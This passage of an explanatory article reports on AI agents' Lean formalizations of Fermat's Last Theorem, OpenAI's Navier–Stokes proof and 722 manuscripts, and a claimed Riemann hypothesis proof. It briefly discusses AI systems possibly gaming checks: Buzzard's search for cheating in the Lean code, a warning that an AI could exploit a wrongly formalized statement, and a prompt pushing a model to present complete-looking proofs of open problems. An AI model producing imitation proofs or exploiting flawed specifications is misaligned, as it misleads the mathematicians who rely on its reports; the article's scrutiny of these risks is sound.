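which defines an elliptic curve called a Frey curve. For each prime ℓ, one can count the solutions of this equation modulo ℓ. The curve is modular if, apart from a few exceptional primes, the counts match the coefficients of a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function of a complex variable. Wiles proved that every curve in a class that includes the Frey curves is modular. An earlier theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that there is a modular form of a very simple type. No such form exists, so neither do a, b and c.

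Much of this argument is not in Wiles's paper. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, points out that Wiles's proof relied on many previously published results. According to a review reproduced in *Math 252*, a university course page, Wiles first matches the curve to a modular form modulo a small prime, then extends the match to the curve itself. For the prime 3, the first step comes from work by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell published around 1980.

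A mathematician can cite such a theorem, but Lean accepts a citation only if the theorem is already in Lean. According to Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*, Mathlib contains most of the mathematics in an undergraduate degree and parts of some master's courses. Buzzard therefore planned for the first phase of his own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem to assume many difficult theorems without proof, as long as they were in print by the end of 1989, as *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* explains. The project runs from 2024 to 2029 and follows a more modern proof.

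### Eleven days of work by Claude

The proof that Anthropic published on 4 September 2026 makes no such assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They proved 30,300 theorems, used 29,500 of them in the final proof, and produced about six billion output tokens. The agents followed an exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which simplifies Wiles's argument. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, occasionally told the agents which topic to work on next.

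The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain how the platform divides up a proof. An agent publishes a theorem's statement in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change the statement after that. Another agent can prove it directly or submit a proof-sketch, which is a Lean proof that uses other published statements, including some that still have no proof. The unproved statements become new tasks, and once they all have proofs, the original theorem does too.

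Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which concerns a cube in n dimensions. The cube has 2^n corners. If someone picks one more than half of them, at least one picked corner must have √n or more picked neighbors. In a square, for instance, any three corners include one that is next to the other two. The proof-sketch rests mainly on three lemmas:

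- A certain matrix A, whose entries are 1 or −1 for neighboring corners and 0 otherwise, has the eigenvalues √n and −√n, each occurring 2^(n−1) times.
- If B is the part of A that belongs to the picked corners, the largest eigenvalue of B is at least as large as the eigenvalue in position 2^(n−1) when those of A are listed from largest to smallest.
- Some picked corner has at least as many picked neighbors as the largest eigenvalue of B.

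The eigenvalue in position 2^(n−1) is √n, so the theorem follows. The second lemma is a special case of a standard fact about matrices, and an agent can prove that fact without knowing anything about cubes.

Anthropic's agents decided what to prove next using a graph that links each theorem statement to the ones it depends on. The graph has no loops, because two theorems that each relied on the other would both remain unproved. Anthropic says the graph let agents work in parallel and helped make up for their deteriorating memory of earlier work.

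Keeping statements and proofs in separate files saved computing time. Lean normally recompiles every file that depends on a changed one, even if the change affects only a proof. When other files import only the statement, an agent can replace the proof without those files having to be recompiled. The descriptions in ordinary language let agents search for a theorem by its meaning, so they were less likely to prove it again under another name.

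*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents running a newer model formalized the theorem again with general programming tools and a shared database. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) reports that this run took 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first, and produced a proof one seventh as long. The second run casts doubt on the conclusion of The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the platform was the only difference between failure and success.

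This time Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, along with definitions, an outline of the classical approach and 47 lemmas from the September work. Within ten minutes the lead agent had set up database tables for tasks, plans, notes and finished work. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem was the hardest part, and one agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1 percent. About 750 agents then split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it. The agents evidently needed a shared record of the remaining work, but they could build one themselves. One run is not enough to tell how much the newer model, the larger team or the head start contributed.

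### What the checks covered

The September proof ends with a theorem whose Lean statement is four lines long. Asher (2026) reproduces it in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* The first three lines name the theorem and introduce an exponent of at least 3 and three positive whole numbers. The last line is Fermat's equation with "not equal" in place of the equals sign. Anyone who knows what powers are can read the statement. The Lean statement of Scholze's theorem is equally short, but a reader has to check several layers of definitions to know what it means.

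Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three main axioms and that the comparator tool matched its statement of the theorem with Mathlib's. Buzzard compiled the code, ran comparator himself and got the same result. Soundness bugs had turned up in Lean weeks before, so he also looked for cheating. According to The Next Web, he had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned about 100 lines, which defined a convenient tactic. He judged a hack extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

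Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents formalized only enough of Barry Mazur's work on elliptic curves for the main argument to cover prime exponents from 17 upward. He adds that an earlier formalization fills the gap, since it covers all odd regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

These checks don't establish that the intermediate theorems match the ones in the literature. Asher had one AI agent compare selected parts of the code with the papers and a second agent challenge its findings. For example, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular curve through certain geometric maps, whereas the Lean definition requires only that the coefficients match. Mathematicians know how to get from one definition to the other, but Asher's agents did not find that step in the code. Some other definitions apply only to Frey curves. The agents may have missed something in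 a project of this size, but Asher found no mathematical error. An unusual intermediate definition can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks every step that leads to it.

### 13 million lines and 129 pages

The de Bruijn factor, named after the creator of Automath, is the usual measure of how much longer a formal proof is than its prose version. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk calculates it by compressing both files and dividing the size of the formal file by that of the prose file. Compression reduces the effect of long names and repeated phrases. For formalizations written by people, he found values of around four, though they vary from project to project.

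Buzzard counted over 13.4 million lines in Anthropic's Lean proof. If a printed page has about 40 lines, Wiles's paper has about 5,000, so the Lean proof is roughly 2,600 times as long. This ratio compares line counts, so it is not a true de Bruijn factor, but compression would not account for such a large difference.

The comparison is misleading because the Lean proof formalizes far more than Wiles's paper. It also has to prove the theorems of Langlands, Tunnell, Ribet and Mazur that the argument uses, and much of the theory behind them. Buzzard refers to thousands of pages of literature. If there were 5,000 pages, for example, the ratio would fall from 2,600 to about 67.

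A ratio of 67 is still high, probably in part because the agents wrote wordy code. Chen and colleagues cite an AI-written formalization of a 500-page combinatorics textbook that took 130,000 lines, or about six and a half for each printed line. Combinatorics needs less groundwork than the theory of modular forms, so that ratio is not a fair target for Fermat. But the second Fermat proof was one seventh as long as the first, which would reduce the ratio from 67 to about 10. The second team started with 47 lemmas from the first, and the figure of 5,000 pages is only a guess. Even so, most of the original factor of 2,600 seems to come from the missing literature and wordy code, and relatively little from the detail that Lean requires.

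### The cost

The Next Web multiplied the six billion output tokens by the public price of a comparable Anthropic model, $50 per million, and got $300,000. It presents this as an illustration, since Anthropic used an internal model and pays less than the list price to run it. The figure leaves out staff time and the computers that compiled the proof. Buzzard has £1 million for his five-year project and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

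Smaller formalizations can be much cheaper. Three people at Anthropic used personal subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a 151,000-line formalization of another textbook cost about $400 in subscriptions, compared with $100,000 for the combinatorics book. They caution that the books, models and ways of counting costs all differ.

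### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard congratulated Anthropic in a statement that the company published, calling the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" that proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone. The work covers algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory, and he was struck that the agents could build one layer of theory on top of another. He expects the same techniques to find errors in the existing literature, reduce the work of referees, and make it possible to check mathematics written by language models, which now takes people a great deal of work.

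He wrote on his blog that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the formal proof. He was already 99.9 percent sure that Wiles's proof was right, and he thinks most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the formal version follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

These two judgments are consistent because his enthusiasm is for what becomes possible if agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days. Some papers in his field assume results that are only "known to the experts". He is particularly uneasy about the current state of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with other areas. A formalization would expose every assumption and every incomplete argument.

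Scholze and Buzzard both mention 99.9 percent, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. As far as Scholze knew, nobody else had read his proof carefully, and much of his research program depended on it. Other mathematicians had studied Wiles's proof for three decades and found new routes to the theorem. Formalization adds most to our confidence when few people have read a proof and many intend to use it, so a typical AI-written proof of a useful lemma is a better candidate for formalization than Fermat's Last Theorem.

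### Can anyone reuse the code?

Buzzard also claims in his statement that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". Yet none of the 13 million lines can currently enter Mathlib, the library that most other Lean projects build on. According to The Next Web, Buzzard, who is one of Mathlib's maintainers, explains that the library does not accept reviews by AI, and that human reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. About 3,000 proposed changes were already open, with more than 600 active in the review queue. Anthropic's proof is more than five times the size of the whole library and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile.

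Chen and colleagues favor a different kind of library, in which each theorem can be imported separately and agents contribute without waiting for a person to review every lemma. People audit only a project's main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones. The 47 lemmas in the second Fermat run show that agents can reuse at least some of this material. But a mathematician who wants a theorem about all elliptic curves gains little from one that applies only to Frey curves. Someone would still have to generalize the theorem, even if Mathlib changed its review policy.

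Buzzard therefore still has work to do. His grant commits him to adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to creating a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will create such a document.

### Thirty-one years between proof and derivation

Mathematicians found the gap in Wiles's first version by reading it, and they accepted the repaired proof without a formal one. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing the proof only a decade later. From 1995 to 2026, mathematicians relied on those readers' judgment that the theorem could be derived from the axioms. Anthropic's proof confirms that the readers were right about the theorem.

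The agents that wrote out Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean had an exposition that specialists had written and studied, so when they could not prove a lemma, they had good reason to suspect their own attempt before the mathematics. Their proof therefore does not show that machines can do without specialist readers. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which followed two months later, had no accepted prose proof behind it.

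## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and 722 manuscripts

Specialists had accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades when Anthropic's agents formalized it. In September and October 2026, OpenAI published machine proofs of results that nobody had established before. It first published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a Lean proof. Four weeks later, it published 722 manuscripts on other open questions, with Lean proofs for fewer than half of their main results.

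### Four versions of one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. Let u be the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and the outside force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but he could not show that they always stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official description accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

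| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all of space | none | motion that starts smooth stays smooth forever |
| B | a space that repeats in every direction | none | the same |
| C | all of space | a smooth one | for some starting motion and force, no smooth motion continues forever |
| D | a space that repeats in every direction | a smooth one | the same |

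OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove statements C and D. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, but its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner. The result does not settle statements A or B, because they concern fluids with no outside force.

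C is hard because of its condition on the force. If w is any smooth, incompressible swirl that vanishes outside some ball, then the flow u = w·t/(1 − t) starts at rest, and its speed becomes infinite as t approaches 1. Substituting u into the equation, with p = 0, gives the force needed to produce this flow. That force includes the term w/(1 − t)², so it also becomes infinite, which C does not allow. In OpenAI's solution, the separate terms of the equation also grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

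A reader of the Lean statement should therefore check the conditions on f carefully. If the statement required the force to be smooth only before t = 1, simple examples like this one would prove it. Fermat's equation fits on one line of Lean, but a formal version of C also has to define smoothness, finite energy and how quickly the force decays at large distances.

### How the agents found it

OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. It also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Its staff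 used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

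### The work of Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July. According to Scientific American, they had worked for about a year, with help from Anthropic's models, on an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had checked this proof in Lean before they had a readable English version.

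OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the pair alleged the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Lean cannot help resolve this dispute, but records of OpenAI's training data might.

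### Outside checks on the proof

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the Lean files as the most important part of the publication, because anyone can run them without having to trust OpenAI. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but wrote that its importance still depended on further scrutiny. A joint statement that eventually had more than 8,000 signatures criticized OpenAI for announcing the result without taking the time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

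Peter Woit of Columbia University, a harsh critic of OpenAI, suggested in *Slopocalypse* (2026) that people might not be able to trust the Lean verification, although he named no error. Infobae still called the solution controversial on 29 November. At that point, confidence in the proof rested mainly on the Lean files, and much less on experts who had worked through the prose. The Lean files are good evidence if independent readers have compared the formal statement with the Clay Institute's and run the proof through up-to-date checkers. Understanding why the terms cancel will probably take longer.

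### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a public repository. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts belong to 372 families, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

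The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. That result did not come from the model's standard procedure, and people edited the manuscript to make it easier to read.

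Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, the main results of about 216 families had only prose proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalized ones could contain errors.

### Three withdrawals and fourteen revisions

The first serious error appeared one day after the release. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the withdrawn papers, dated 18 September, was about a case of the Hodge conjecture for certain eight-dimensional spaces.

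OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and one outdated citation among the changes. These faults vary in seriousness, so the total of seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts is a poor measure of how many theorems were wrong. Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals at the end of November.

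Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. Both may have played a part. If an internal audit found the error within a day of publication, OpenAI could have run it before publishing.

Withdrawals account for 0.4 percent of the manuscripts, and withdrawals and revisions together account for 2.4 percent. Both figures reflect only what people noticed in the first day. Retraction Watch reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects more errors to emerge. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks most of the results will turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

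### Did the formalized results do better?

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. This is only weak evidence that formalization prevents errors, because a single sign error caused all three withdrawals and 58 percent of the main results lacked a Lean proof. Even if formalization made no difference, one error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among those results. A better comparison would require knowing how many of the fourteen revised manuscripts had Lean proofs and which of their faults affected a theorem.

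Lean's kernel would reject a step that relied on a wrong sign, which is a stronger reason to trust the formalized results. The manuscript's prose could still contain the mistake, so a reader could learn an incorrect argument for a true theorem.

In an earlier release, on 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from a version of Astra in a 249-page collection, with Lean proofs for all of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* notes that none of the formal proofs contained `sorry`. Experts still read the manuscripts over the following days. Scientific American reports that they found other mathematicians' recent ideas, without proper citations, in two of the most exciting results. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. Mathematicians use citations to find out what is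 new in a paper and which earlier work it depends on, and a Lean check does not cover either of these.

### Refereeing a prose proof

When a mathematician submits a prose proof to a journal, the editor has to find one or more specialists willing to referee it. The referees judge whether the result is correct, new and interesting. They rarely rework every line, but concentrate on steps that look surprising or doubtful and often trust a competent author to have handled the routine ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results typically need months or even years of expert review.

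Careful readers still miss errors, as they did with Kempe's proof. Famous cases like that one don't show how often errors get through in ordinary papers, which few people recheck after publication. A low rate of known errors may partly reflect a lack of interest in rechecking.

Machine-written prose makes refereeing harder. Terence Tao has warned that AI-written text looks convincing whether the mathematics is right or wrong. When a human writes a proof, clumsy wording or a vague explanation often marks a step the author did not understand. A language model can write just as smoothly about a false step as about a correct one, so referees lose one of their best ways to tell which steps need closer checking.

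A test called First Proof gives some idea of how this works at research level. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. They kept their own solutions encrypted until the week ended. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that proofs in such specialized areas are hard to verify without expert review. The company first thought its model had solved six of the problems, then withdrew one of those claims, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports. So at least one of the six proofs had passed the company's own review and then failed a closer reading. Scientific American reports that experts soon questioned several submissions that had looked credible at first, and that proper vetting would take days. These experts had an advantage that readers of the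 October manuscripts lack, because the people who set the problems already knew how to solve them.

If one specialist took five working days to check each of the roughly 216 unformalized families, checking them all would take 1,080 working days, or more than four years. Mathematicians could share the checking, but only a few people are qualified to read any given manuscript, and they have other work.

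### Finding the papers worth reading

Before checking a manuscript, mathematicians had to find it and decide whether it mattered. OpenAI published about 40 pages of abstracts as a guide, but Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that list overwhelming. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

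Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other mathematicians better than before.

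Townsend would have preferred OpenAI to announce the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have started with results whose correctness was hardly in doubt, and the sign error would probably not have reached the public. But this would also have delayed many results that are probably right, and other mathematicians might have spent the extra months working on questions the model had already answered. The case for waiting is strongest for manuscripts that other manuscripts rely on, because a mistake in one carries over to the others.

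### What nobody can check without the model

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He is right, even if every proof is written in Lean, because a finished proof contains everything needed to check the theorem but does not record how many attempts preceded it or how much help the model received.

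The model solved or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, an apparent success rate of about 9 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which problems OpenAI tried and how it decided which answers to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the unsolved problems too, which the company says number in the thousands. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did choose some of the problems, it may have favored ones it could solve, and the success rate would be a less reliable guide to how well it does on problems that mathematicians choose.

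Mowshowitz quotes a line from the prompt that told the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". This may discourage a model from giving up too early. It also required the model to write something that looked like a complete proof in the thousands of cases where it had none, so whoever selected the manuscripts had to separate the real proofs from the imitations. As with AI graders on hard problems, even a low error rate in that selection could let many bad proofs through.

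### The advisory group's recommendations

The dispute over Navier–Stokes led to the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 29 September, a week before the release, it published recommendations for AI companies. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and Engadget describe most of them, and Woit quotes the request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed some of this advice:

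| Recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Publish promptly, through the usual academic channels | Published on GitHub, and said it was still exploring sites run by the community |
| Name the model | Called it only an internal frontier model |
| Disclose the prompts | Did not release the prompts for individual problems |
| Disclose the computing used | Gave an average, but no figures for individual problems |
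| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it was important to continue such tests |

OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and set up a correction procedure that keeps earlier versions public. Woit's judgment that the company completely ignored the recommendations is therefore too harsh. But outsiders would need the missing details to test its claims about the model. The group also asked companies not to turn mathematical results into marketing, and critics thought OpenAI had done so. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

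Engadget reported that the advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. In its statement, as quoted by Woit, the group left it to "the mathematical community" to assess how well OpenAI followed the recommendations. That sentence is about how OpenAI published the results, not whether any of the proofs are correct. The confusion may have arisen because the group also described the release as including solutions to hundreds of open questions.

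### Holding a claim back

OpenAI handled a later claim about Yang–Mills theory differently. Physicists use this kind of field theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, and it is the subject of another Millennium problem. The company gave its material to an outside group, which kept it private for about a month while checking it. In late November the group released 1,147 pages along with its assessments, as Woit recounts in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). The group said it had felt responsible for checking such an important claim before distributing it. Woit objected that OpenAI had already publicized the claim, so keeping the material secret only prevented other experts from challenging it. His objection is persuasive, because private review makes sense before an announcement, as when a journal referees a paper, but once a claim is public, people need to see the argument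 for it.

According to Woit, the experts who assessed the central material mainly checked that the Lean statements agree with the claims in ordinary language. That is a sensible use of their time, but it leaves open whether the theorems deserve OpenAI's descriptions. The company described one part as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. Woit replied that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. He also disputes that the main result solves half of the Millennium problem.

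Even so, Woit accepts that an AI-written paper may be worth reading despite its bad writing if it contains a Lean-verified proof of something new and important. He sees no such reason to read AI-written theories of physics, where a kernel can check the mathematics but not whether the theory describes particles correctly.

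## The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. It extends in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except s = 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that ζ(s) is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at numbers whose real part is 1/2.

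The zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a standard formula's estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error up to any number x above 2,657 is less than √x · ln(x)/(8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. This limit would hold even when x is far too large for anyone to count the primes below it.

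On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, posted a four-page note on his website in which he wrote that he believed he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released it only as Lean code, in 14 archive files, with no explanatory paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, about 30 percent more lines than Anthropic's first Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Volunteers who unpacked the files found around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

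As Maier points out, people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Until someone ran the code, mathematicians had little reason beyond Alpöge's reputation to believe the note.

### Alpöge's account of the search

Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a failed attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did raise the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no way for such approaches to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Even a result for 100 percent of the zeros would allow exceptions, because the percentage measures density. By that measure, 100 percent of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many perfect squares.

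The November proof took a different approach, which descends from Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In its simplest form, the method counts points by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them with high multiplicity, meaning that many of its derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. So if it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, N is at most D/m, and a large m gives a tight limit.

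Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the note, in which Alpöge says that he steered the work toward a setting that resembled a simpler problem and that Claude then found the replacement. The replacement uses theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function, comparable to the modular forms in Wiles's proof, into one with a different group of symmetries. Claude proposed a long chain of theta lifts, each imitating the effect of multiplicity.

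The chain is used to estimate the von Mangoldt sum, which adds ln p for every power of a prime p up to some limit X. For X = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is ln 2,520, or about 7.83. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the sum never differs from X by much more than √X. The chain Claude suggested also had length √X, and Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

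The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Its first entry is the "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz identifies as an OpenAI announcement. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts that day, so a competitor's release apparently gave Alpöge and Claude a starting point. The decisive combination of methods came on 15 November, and the proof of a generalized hypothesis followed a day later.

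Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." No one can confirm this from the Lean files. His employer also had an interest in the story, since he published the note one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected the cynical explanation. His motives don't affect whether a kernel accepts the proof, but his account of Claude's part in it deserves more caution than the theorem.

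Alpöge wrote in the note that he had released only Lean because a prose version would be unreadable "slop", adding in a footnote that his attempt at one had passed 250,000 pages. He later said the figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The text was unpublished, so outsiders could not check its length, and news reports repeated the false figure until he corrected it.

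### Buzzard's four criteria

Mathematicians already had a standard for judging Alpöge's files. On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published a blog post with four criteria for a claim that Lean has checked a proof. The formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, the theorem in the code must match the statement, and the proof must be valid.

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared on 21 November that the proof met all four. In their joint statement, reprinted by IT之家 (2026), they express "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Much of the detailed evidence is in a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had asked for a chance to replicate OpenAI's claims.

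### The formal statement

Alpöge did not write the formal statement himself. He proved one that was already in Mathlib:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

ℂ is the type of complex numbers, and `s.re` is the real part of s. The statement means that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The 1/2 has its usual value because the real part is a real number. Lean would round it down to 0 if it were dividing whole numbers.

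A reader might still doubt that `riemannZeta` is the usual zeta function. Its definition in Mathlib is technical, but a reader can rely on two theorems instead of studying it. The record of the change that added the formal hypothesis, mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, lists both. One is that `riemannZeta` is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. The other is that it equals the usual sum when the real part of s is greater than 1. Together, these properties determine the function everywhere except at s = 1.

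The exception matters because the true zeta function has no finite value at s = 1, where Mathlib's construction gives it the junk value (γ − ln 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. If that value were 0, a version of the hypothesis that didn't exclude s = 1 would be trivially false. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they built this part of Mathlib. They credit Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg with spotting the junk-value issue, and warn that an AI system could exploit a wrongly formalized statement. Their paper appeared in a journal sixteen months before Alpöge's release, after which people read the definitions by hand again.

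Volunteers also tested the statement by deriving a known consequence from it. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Combining Alpöge's library with an earlier formalization gives a Lean proof of Robin's inequality. Readers can understand the inequality without knowing complex analysis, and it would have been hard to derive if the formal statement had been subtly too weak.

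### Compiling the code

By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the library without errors. They could do this because a Lean project includes files that fix the exact version of Lean and of every library it uses, according to the Lean community's advice for people who think they have proved something. Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib.

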